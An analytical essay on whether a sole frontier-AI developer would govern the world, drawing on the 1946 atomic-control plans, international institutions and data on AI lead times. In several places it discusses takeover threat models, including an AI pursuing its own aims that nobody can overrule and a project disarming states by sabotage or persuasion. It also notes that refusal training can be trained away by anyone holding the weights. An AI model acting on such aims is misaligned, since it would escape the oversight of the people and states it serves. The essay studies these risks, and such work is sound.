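The United Nations Security Council comes closest to a world government on paper. The UN Charter (1945) bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except through enforcement measures under Chapter VII. The Council decides when a threat to the peace justifies such measures. In 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace, so its authority is potentially broad. It also does well on permanence. The Charter has no withdrawal clause, and any amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members. Indonesia left the UN in 1965 but returned the next year.

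The UN Security Council lacks supremacy because each permanent member can veto its decisions. It can impose sanctions on Iran or North Korea but not on the United States, China or Russia. It also has little independence, since its ambassadors vote as their governments instruct and it relies on member states for troops.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more independence and much less power. It employs its own inspectors, and its staff may not take instructions from governments. But its Statute requires it to ensure only "so far as it is able" that the help it gives does not serve a military purpose. If its work raises a question of international peace, it must notify the United Nations Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. A member may leave by written notice, as North Korea did in 1994 before testing a nuclear weapon in 2006. An AI agency on this model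 might be very useful, but on its own it would not govern anyone.

The European Coal and Steel Community is harder to classify. In 1952 six countries, including France and West Germany, put their coal and steel industries, both essential to war, under a High Authority of nine people who were forbidden to take instructions from governments. The Authority could tax producers, fine companies and make binding decisions, and it was much more independent than the IAEA. Its legal remit was narrow, though much of the economy then depended on coal and steel.

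The European Coal and Steel Community had limited supremacy even over its six members. When unsold coal piled up in 1959, its High Authority wanted to declare a crisis and impose production quotas, but the national ministers refused consent. The founding treaty was also limited to fifty years and expired in 2002. So the Community did not govern its members, but it showed that states can give an international body real power over a strategic industry.

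CERN is easier to rule out as a world government. It has its own staff and laboratories, but it has no power over outsiders, and members can leave, as Spain did in 1969 before rejoining in 1983.

A sole frontier developer's strongest peaceful threat would be to cut a country off from its AI, and the force of that threat depends on how much better its AI is than the next-best system. If the developer's AI raises a country's income by 10 percent and publicly available models raise it by 9 percent, losing access costs the country about 1 percent of its income. Few governments would surrender control of their armies or taxes to avoid that. If the developer's AI still raised income by 10 percent but public models raised it by only 1 percent, losing access would cost about 9 percent, which is a severe recession.

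More than income is at stake, and a small technical lead could matter more in cyberwarfare than in accounting. The developer might also have the legal right to stop others from training large models, but that right would be supreme only if someone could enforce it against the strongest state. With a modest lead, the developer could not do so alone. It would have some breadth and perhaps a good deal of independence, but no supremacy. This is close to the least dramatic outcome that Forethought considers, in which existing governments adapt to AGI without much disruption. A developer far enough ahead to overpower every army could enforce the right without help.

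### Who would be governing

Saying that "the body" governs treats an organisation as if it were one person. The board, a powerful member state, the staff and the AI systems might all have some claim to be the real government, and it is hard to tell which of them is until they disagree. If the board votes to withdraw a model but the largest member state objects and the engineers delay, whoever gets their way is in charge, at least of that decision.

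On paper, a project's governing board would usually be in charge. Forethought thinks the most obvious arrangement is for the board to have final authority over the model specification, both when the text is unclear and when someone wants to change it. Since the AI systems would follow that specification, the board would by default control them and their successors.

However, a single member can control a board. MacAskill's draft treaty gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide alone anything that needs only a simple majority. If the project came to dominate the world, it would be more accurate to say that the United States governed, with its partners in a junior role. The project would fail the test of independence, but outsiders would be no freer than under a project that passed it.

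Weber's lecture also gives a reason to watch the monopoly's staff. He observed that power in political parties really rests with those who "handle the work continuously", or with those on whom the organisation depends financially or personally. A board of ministers that met four times a year would rely heavily on the engineers who knew what the models could do. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, as Lu summarises him, expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of states, much as domestic governments do.

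Weber also thought that lasting rule requires an obedient staff and control of the material means of administration. Where officials owned their own weapons and equipment, as feudal nobles did, the ruler had to share power with them. The modern state took over the equipment and put its officials on salaries. Proposals for a sole AI developer differ in a similar way: MAGIC's scientists would own none of the machines they used, whereas the contractors and host countries in MacAskill's design would have resources they could withhold.

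Advanced AI complicates this picture because it could be both the staff and the equipment. Weber's ideal official carries out an order she believes to be wrong as conscientiously as if she agreed with it. An AI system that reliably did this would leave its superiors in charge and let them govern with the cooperation of far fewer human officials. If the system instead pursued its own aims and nobody could overrule it, the AI would be the government, and the board would be among its subjects. Less dramatically, the AI might obey every order but prepare all of the board's forecasts and options. The board would still make the final decision, but it might seldom have an independent reason to disagree.

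## The 1946 plan for an international monopoly on atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give the most dangerous atomic energy activities to an international authority and forbid them to everyone else, including the United States. The plan is the closest precedent for a sole developer of frontier AI.

The United States, Britain and Canada declared in November 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to study international control. To prepare the American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The only physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the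 Los Alamos laboratory. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the episode for lessons about technologies such as AI, attributes most of the drafting to Oppenheimer. After about seven weeks the consultants produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

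### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants unanimously gave up their initial idea, which was to outlaw atomic bombs, let each country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes, and send inspectors to check compliance. They objected mainly that most of the work is the same for peaceful and military purposes. A reactor that makes electricity from uranium also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. Inspectors at a lawful plant would therefore have to find out what its owners intended to do with the product. Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to start a secret programme of its own.

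The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such an agency. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which separates out the type of uranium used in bombs, would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to question people of every rank, pry into industrial secrets and keep track of scientists, perhaps even students. The consultants thought Americans would dislike this as much as anyone. They expected the job to attract the sort of people who had enforced the prohibition of alcohol. They also thought that inspectors who did no research would soon fall behind the people they were inspecting, and would then be unable to search intelligently for factories that worked on principles they had never heard of.

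The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that one international body own every uranium mine. Anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the law, whatever their purpose, and the mine alone would be a "red light". A compute threshold works the same way, because an inspector who finds an unauthorised training run above the limit does not have to establish what the model is for.

The consultants were probably too pessimistic about inspection. Since 1957 the IAEA has inspected reactors that remain in national hands, which is roughly the arrangement the consultants rejected. About thirty countries operate nuclear power reactors, and nine have nuclear weapons. Inspection is only one reason most countries with reactors have not built bombs, since alliances and export controls have also discouraged them.

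### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Only the Authority could do work that solved one of the main problems of making a bomb, which were getting the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. It would therefore own the world's uranium mines, refineries and stockpiles, as well as the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. It would also control thorium, a metal that a country with some uranium could use to make more bomb material.

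The plan looked manageable because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and geologists believed that rich deposits formed only under special conditions. The Authority would continually survey the world so that it knew more about these deposits than any government did.

Countries and companies could still do the work that Barnard and colleagues considered safe, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and, later, operating some power stations. They would need licences, and governments would lease their fuel from the Authority. Because the Authority would still own the fuel, its engineers would have a right to visit the reactors, and could give technical advice and inspect on the same visit. If the Authority suspected illegal work at a site it had no right to enter, it would have to take its evidence to a body such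 as the International Court, which could then request access.

The licensed power stations, considered safe, would depend for their fuel on the dangerous operations run by the Authority. The Authority's own reactors would generate about as much power as the licensed stations, so about half of all atomic power would be under an international monopoly.

The Authority would also do research, including on bombs. The consultants wanted it to be the first to discover any new route to a weapon, because it would have to keep revising the line between safe and dangerous work. They left open which revisions would need approval from governments or the Security Council. They wanted the Authority to leave as much as possible in national hands, to avoid a concentration of power that "might make the price of security seem too high".

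The line between safe and dangerous work was weaker than the consultants hoped. It relied partly on denaturing, or mixing the leased fuel with another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a skilled country could remove the added isotope, though they thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. Critics attacked the idea almost at once. By 9 April, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had assembled a group of its scientists to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Zaidi and Dafoe call denaturing a speculative technical fix that history has not borne out. Without it, many of the licensed power stations would have counted as dangerous, and the Authority's monopoly would have had to be much larger.

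### Spreading the plants among countries

Every plant the Authority owned would be in some country, and that country could use its army to seize it. Barnard and colleagues did not think the Authority could prevent this. They thought a United Nations guard might be desirable but could be "little more than a token". They proposed instead that the charter should spread plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance", so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs.

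Suppose the Authority had ten equal plants. If all ten were in the United States, an American seizure would leave everyone else with none. If five countries had two each, a country that seized its own two would face four others with eight between them. Seizing an international plant would also make the country's intentions obvious, so the others could start preparing the same day.

But the scheme would also bring each country that hosted an Authority plant closer to a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, thought a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, but one that seized a plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Countries without plants would have to trust the hosts to restrain one another. The consultants accepted these risks because they thought the alternative was an arms race with no warning. They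 also wanted to keep stockpiles small and design the plants to be hard to convert.

The Authority would take over in stages, starting with raw materials, and the American plants would stay where they were while others were built elsewhere. If the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead. The consultants meant this to reassure Americans, but it gave the Soviet Union a reason to object.

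### What Baruch added

President Truman chose Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission, partly because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and changed their plan before he presented it on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority and its monopoly on dangerous work but added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Offences would include possessing a bomb, separating bomb material, seizing the Authority's property, wilfully interfering with its work and running a dangerous project without a licence.

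Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" in the Security Council, though only on matters of atomic energy. The consultants had not asked for this. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes their report as relying on openness and American–Soviet cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

Baruch also expected the Authority to gain power that did not depend on the law. It was to lead the world in atomic research, which would give it, in his words, "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge".

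The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the system of control was working. The first steps would include a survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the Americans could learn what the Soviet Union had and then abandon the process, having given up very little. Truman's secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, made the same complaint at the time. He compared the Soviet Union to a card player with only two cards, its secrecy about its research and its secrecy about its uranium, and said the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

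Wallace also thought the quarrel over the veto was pointless, as did Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann. If a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed, and if they were unwilling to fight, a vote would not help them. Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise on it.

### The Soviet reply and the vote

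Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. No international body would own mines or plants, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure countries kept the agreement. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

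Each side's plan required the other to give up its advantage first. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before they could be sure that nobody else was building them. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory while American factories went on making bombs. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, focused on this last point. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the United States could have used inspections to find targets, and that openness might have weakened the Soviet regime. They doubt that any monitoring system could have given the Americans enough information to reassure them without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's survival.

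The Soviet Union also distrusted the Authority itself. The United States and its allies held most of the votes at the United Nations, and Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. On this view, the Authority would have subjected the Soviet Union to a rival government.

On 31 December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The commission could only make recommendations, and everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. Talks continued without result, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. *The failed plan to centralize the world's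 nukes* (2026), an essay, reports that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 and that governments created the much weaker IAEA in 1957.

Perhaps neither side wanted an agreement very much. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. If they are right, the plan's failure is weak evidence about how well the Authority would have worked, and better evidence of how hard it is to found such a body when one state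 is ahead and its main rival expects to catch up.

### World government and preventive war

Many people at the time saw that the plan raised the question of world government. Oppenheimer wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* in June 1946 that it would set up a world government in the field of atomic energy, and that countries would renounce their sovereignty in that field. In September the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Debate on World Government or Discussion of Atomic Energy Control* (1946) reported that both supporters and opponents of world government backed the proposals. American officials were less patient with calls for a full world government, and when Einstein repeated his in 1947 and 1948, the State Department called him naive.

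The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that a limited authority would not be enough. In an October 1946 article, he argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force, including the only atomic bombs and the only plants for making them, could permanently prevent great wars. He was willing to use the American monopoly to create such a government, and according to Zaidi and Dafoe, he wanted the United States to threaten war as part of his plan for peace. A member of the audience at one of his speeches remembered him going further and arguing that America should attack the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, because a later war would be far worse. That account is second-hand. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot openly proposed that the United States give the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities attacked with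 atomic bombs.

The United States was the only country with atomic weapons for four years, but it still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. It never tried to impose the plan by force, and an attempt might well have failed. It had about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and 13 a year later, though one military plan had assumed 196. It did not know where many of the targets were, and the Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. The American public was also tired of war.

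### How close the Authority came to a world government

The Authority's powers would have been narrow. It would have governed mining, enrichment, plutonium and bomb research. It would also have supplied a good deal of electricity, but scientists expected atomic power to supplement coal and oil rather than replace them. Its decisions would have mattered enormously in a war but would have had little effect on schools, taxes or most industries.

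The Authority would not have had supremacy. If a great power had seized its plants, the Authority could only have raised the alarm and left the fighting to other states. The consultants' scheme for spreading the plants relied on a balance of power between states because the Authority had no power of its own. Baruch's rule against vetoes would have let other countries authorise the punishment of a great power, but would not have given them the means to carry it out. The consultants did not say what should happen to the American bombs. Some Americans wanted to destroy them, while others wanted the United Nations to use them for policing. If the Authority had kept these bombs, and no one else had any, it would have been closer to the government Russell wanted.

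On paper the Authority would have been fairly independent, with its own property, an international staff and income from selling by-products. The Security Council or another UN organ would have overseen it, much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. In practice it would have operated only as long as its host countries allowed.

Unlike the later nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Baruch's outline gave members no right to withdraw. But the Authority could not have forced a great power to stay, and the consultants designed the plan so that members would be reasonably safe if it collapsed. Oppenheimer's description was accurate about the law the plan would have created, but without supremacy the Authority could have governed atomic energy only as long as the great powers agreed to let it.

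### From uranium to software

The consultants' reasons for distrusting inspection apply fairly well to AI. The same model can serve peaceful and military purposes, and regulators who have never trained a frontier model may not recognise a dangerous new method. Their remedy also applies, but it has the same drawback, because a body that must lead the world in research to catch violators will itself have the most advanced technology.

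The politics of the transition may also be similar. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. MacAskill's plan, with its American voting majority, is open to the objection that Skobeltsyn made in 1946.

The greatest difference between atomic energy and AI is in the materials. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear energy uses a well-defined set of techniques and specific materials that are unevenly distributed around the world, and that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide. AI used as a weapon need not be expensive or difficult to hide. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since inspectors can count them and few companies can make them. But businesses everywhere use these chips for ordinary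 work, so possession alone cannot serve as a warning sign.

Control of a scarce material can also fail. In December 1945 Groves claimed that a trust set up by the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's uranium output. He usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. Whoever controlled nearly all of today's chip supply might similarly underestimate what a determined state could find or make for itself.

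Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies lead AI development and that AI is already a major part of the economy. Nuclear technology, by contrast, was run by governments in its early decades, and its commercial value was uncertain. A monopoly on frontier AI would therefore take away something that many people already use and profit from. They also argue that additional nuclear weapons are worth much less once a country can be sure of retaliating after any attack. They see no such limit for AI. If there is none, a state that had matched its rivals would still have a reason to cheat.

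Denaturing also has a rough counterpart in AI. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests before releasing it, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away, usually for far less than it costs to remove an isotope from reactor fuel.

The biggest problem with comparing AI to atomic energy is that model weights can be copied. When plutonium is removed from a store, less remains, and a country that seizes a plant gets only that plant. Someone who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, perhaps without anyone noticing, and can run the model as soon as they have enough chips. An AI monopoly could balance the hardware by spreading its data centres among countries, as the consultants wanted to do with reactors, but a host country that copied the weights would have a complete copy of the monopoly's best model, and the other countries might get no warning.

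## Whether a sole AI developer would govern the world

The Atomic Development Authority could not have overruled a great power, because owning the world's uranium would not have given it an army. A sole developer of frontier AI might get the equivalent of an army from the technology itself. This could happen suddenly, if an intelligence explosion left the developer stronger than every state. The developer could also gain power over states gradually, if they came to need its AI and its legal monopoly left them no other supplier.

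### The argument from an intelligence explosion

MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar set out the sudden version in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. Their argument is about the first project to build AGI, whether or not the law protects it from competition. A sole developer would probably be that project, unless someone secretly broke the ban or AGI already existed when states founded the monopoly. The argument has five premises:

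1. The project can align its AGI.
2. The project's governing board chooses what the AGI is to aim at and whom it is to obey.
3. AGI leads to an intelligence explosion, which quickly produces superintelligence.
4. Superintelligence gives the project a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination.
5. Nobody outside the project checks it in time.

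If all five are true, at some point the project determines what happens next for the world. It could give power back, for instance by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but nobody could force it to.

MacAskill and Hadshar think an intelligence explosion is fairly likely, but they give no probability for the whole argument. If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 70 percent each, it would be about 17 percent. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show how much a little doubt about each premise reduces confidence in the conclusion.

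### Alignment and the board

Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable system will do what its developers intend. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), cites uncertainty about alignment as his reason for avoiding recursive self-improvement without human oversight. MacAskill and Hadshar treat a takeover by misaligned AI as a separate possibility and assume that alignment is achievable.

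The assumption is awkward for supporters of a monopoly because it implies that the better a sole developer solves alignment, the more reliably its systems will follow orders, including orders to dominate other states.

The second premise is also open to doubt, because a board with formal authority over the AI may not actually control it. A chief executive or an engineer with access to the training process might give the system different instructions. MacAskill and Hadshar raise this danger for private companies, where the chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it, or ignore it once AGI arrived. But this would only change who ruled through the project, without protecting anyone outside it.

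A better objection is that the founders could limit what the board may order. They could write into the model specification that the AI must refuse to help anyone, including the board, attack a state or seize power. But by default the board would have the final say on changing the specification, so it could remove the limit. To make the limit hold, the founders would have to prevent the board from amending it and give members a way to verify which specification the engineers had used.

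### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most direct evidence on the third premise comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Its team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the newsletter writer Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that growth in training compute did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

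The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning.

An intelligence explosion would require gains in the pace to compound, so a single doubling is not enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the gains do compound, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this seriously but notes that the estimates could be wrong, bottlenecks could appear, or the laboratories could stop. A sole developer could stop more easily than today's companies can because it would have no rivals. Whether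 the third premise holds therefore depends partly on what the developer chooses, and a monopoly that did what its supporters want might make it false.

Other evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models on the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

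The fast decline may have a more ordinary explanation. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In early 2026 it may have fixed the problem, then applied two years of ordinary human research at once and used the computing power that had built up. The published figures fit this fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining had improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, the fast decline should end once it has used the accumulated research and computing power.

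Pretraining loss is also a poor guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. METR's work at Anthropic is therefore more relevant to the premise than the loss curve, despite the redactions. It supports the claim that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show whether the effect will compound.

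### How much a lead is worth

The fourth premise depends on how far ahead the project gets, and the same lead in time is worth more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every *d* months and outsiders follow the same path *L* months behind, the leader's capability has doubled *L*/*d* more times than theirs, which puts it ahead by a factor of

gap = 2^(*L*/*d*).

| Doubling time | Outsiders 3 months behind | Outsiders 6 months behind |
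|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 3.5 months | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |
| Half a month | 64 | 4,096 |

Halving the doubling time squares the gap. METR's "time horizon" offers a realistic doubling time. It is the length of task that a model completes in about half of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR used to estimate that this length doubled every 7 months, but for models released in 2024 and 2025 it has doubled about every 3.5 months.

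Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, give a rough idea of how far behind outsiders would be, because anyone with enough chips can run them. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best one on 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available proprietary models. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in October 2025.

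The gap between open-weight and frontier models depends on what one measures. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity, which matters more than most subjects to who could overpower whom. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a similar but slightly lower range of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found gaps of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune their models to public ones.

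Leads between companies have also been short. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-4 led its capability index for about a year after March 2023, and that the next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

With a lag of three to seven months and capability doubling every 3.5 months, the gap in capability is a factor of 1.8 to 4. That is a considerable commercial advantage but not enough to rule anyone. If the pace doubled, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, a three-month lead would produce a 3.3-fold gap. If it rose sevenfold, as the improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss did, capability would double every half month and the same lead would produce a 64-fold gap. For a three-month lead to produce a 1,000-fold gap, capability would have to double about every nine days.

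### What the formula leaves out

Outsiders might not speed up as the leader does. Suppose capability doubles every three months and outsiders are three months behind, so the leader is twice as capable. The leader then gets AI researchers that nobody else has, and its doubling time drops to half a month. After six months, the leader's capability has doubled 12 times and the outsiders' has doubled twice, which makes the leader 2,048 times as capable. If outsiders instead got equivalent AI researchers three months after the leader did, the leader would be 64 times as capable, and that ratio would then hold steady.

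Copying shortens outsiders' lag behind the leader. A thief who takes the model's weights eliminates the lag in a day, however long it was. Outsiders can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is slower but needs only access to the product. A sole developer could reduce this risk by selling access to fewer people, but it would earn less and spread the benefits less widely.

The measured gaps may also be smaller than the real ones, because they compare only models that companies have released. As Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A sole developer would have no competitor forcing it to release anything, so outsiders might not know how far ahead it was.

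Physical limits might slow everyone down. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. An AI whose capability doubled every half month would double 18 times in those nine months, so nearly all of the improvement would have to come from better algorithms. Researchers also need chips to test those algorithms.

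Outsiders who stole or downloaded an excellent model might still lack the chips to run more than a small number of copies, while the monopoly ran millions. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity.

### From a lead to domination

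MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that superintelligence might let a project automate more than 99 percent of the economy, rapidly build its own army, disarm every other military power without bloodshed, and stop others from developing superintelligence by sabotage, persuasion or force. They call this speculative. In their view, the outcome depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts, and how much of it can happen without outside help. If the project still had to buy chips from abroad, its suppliers would have a chance to intervene.

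In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject this view entirely. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but slowly. In their account, researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and organisations gradually adopt them and reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, so they expect the transformation of the economy to take decades. They also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

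If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, a sole developer could become extremely rich while armies, courts and tax offices carried on much as before. They also warn that drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal. They do not discuss a monopoly in that passage, but the warning seems to apply to one, since few measures would be as drastic.

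AI research has progressed very fast since then, but this does not refute their claim about adoption. A model can get better at mathematics every month while hospitals take years to change how they work. Their argument is less convincing when applied to a single project seeking power, because the project could use its own systems without waiting for millions of businesses to adopt them.

How much its AI would help a sole developer overpower governments depends on the task. Software attacks need little manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. Building an army takes metal, energy and time, even with excellent engineers. To disarm a nuclear power, the developer would also have to find or disable its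 missile submarines before any could fire. A superintelligence might manage this, but a large advantage in writing software does not imply that the developer could.

The Firefox test also counts against the premise because anyone can download the model used in it. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, no longer believe that AI's offensive abilities can be limited to benign actors. A sole developer would probably face opponents who already had capable AI.

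### Who could stop it in time

MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company would be the easiest kind of project to restrain, because its government starts with far more force, can monitor the company, and can take it over or threaten to. A project run by one government has no such authority above it at home, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential parts for making chips, until they got access to the model weights.

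MacAskill and Hadshar argue that a coalition would be harder to check than one country because it would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside. For example, the Netherlands could put pressure on an American project by stopping exports of ASML's machines, but if it joined the project, outsiders would lose a possible ally.

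The usual reply is that members of a coalition can check one another, and MacAskill and Hadshar agree. In a footnote, they suppose that a democratic leader has a 20 percent chance of trying to make the project autocratic. If leaders of four countries all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This assumes that the leaders turn authoritarian independently, but political movements often spread between countries. It also assumes that every leader's agreement is necessary. If one country could outvote the rest, the chance would be 20 percent again. Even a coalition that never became autocratic at home could still dominate outsiders, because internal checks protect members much more than outsiders.

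If the project's capability doubles every half month, outside governments that take three months to agree on a response will face a project 64 times as capable as it was when they started talking.

But outsiders might start talking much earlier. MacAskill and Hadshar accept that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal model weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. The fifth premise is therefore weakest when outsiders believe the other four. A monopoly founded by public treaty would give them years of warning, while a secret national project might give them very little. MacAskill and Hadshar want the project to offer outsiders large benefits and credible reassurance that it will respect their sovereignty. It is hard to see how that reassurance could be credible, since nobody could hold the project to its promise after an intelligence explosion.

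### A monopoly without an explosion

A sole developer would also have power that did not depend on an intelligence explosion. From its first day, it would control an input useful in almost every kind of work and decide who received it, and the law would bar others from making a substitute.

Many companies have some of this power. A dominant supplier can raise its prices or refuse a customer, and a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a time. We call this market power because it mostly affects people who want to buy something, and because a legislature can change the rules if the company abuses its position.

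A central bank is a closer comparison. It issues the money that everyone uses and decides which institutions may borrow from it, and the police arrest anyone else who prints that money. These are governmental powers, but few people would say that the bank governs the country, because parliament can rewrite its statute and the police do not work for it. A sole AI developer would have no world parliament above it. Its member states would have to control it themselves, which they could do only if they agreed with one another and remained stronger than the developer.

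On the first day, the monopoly might not be worth very much. The ban could not recall open-weight models that people had already downloaded, so a country that lost access to the monopoly's AI would fall back about three months. But if the ban worked perfectly and outsiders made no progress, they would fall one month further behind every month. Starting three months behind, with a doubling time of 3.5 months, the gap after *t* months would be

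gap = 2^((3 + *t*)/3.5).

Even without acceleration, the leader would be ahead by a factor of about 210 after two years. An effective ban can therefore produce a very large gap by itself.

Outsiders would still find better algorithms and get more out of training runs below the legal limit, which would narrow the gap. The developer might also use its freedom from competition to proceed more slowly and carefully, which would give it less power over those it excludes. If its capability doubled only once a year, the gap after two years would be a factor of about 7 instead of 210.

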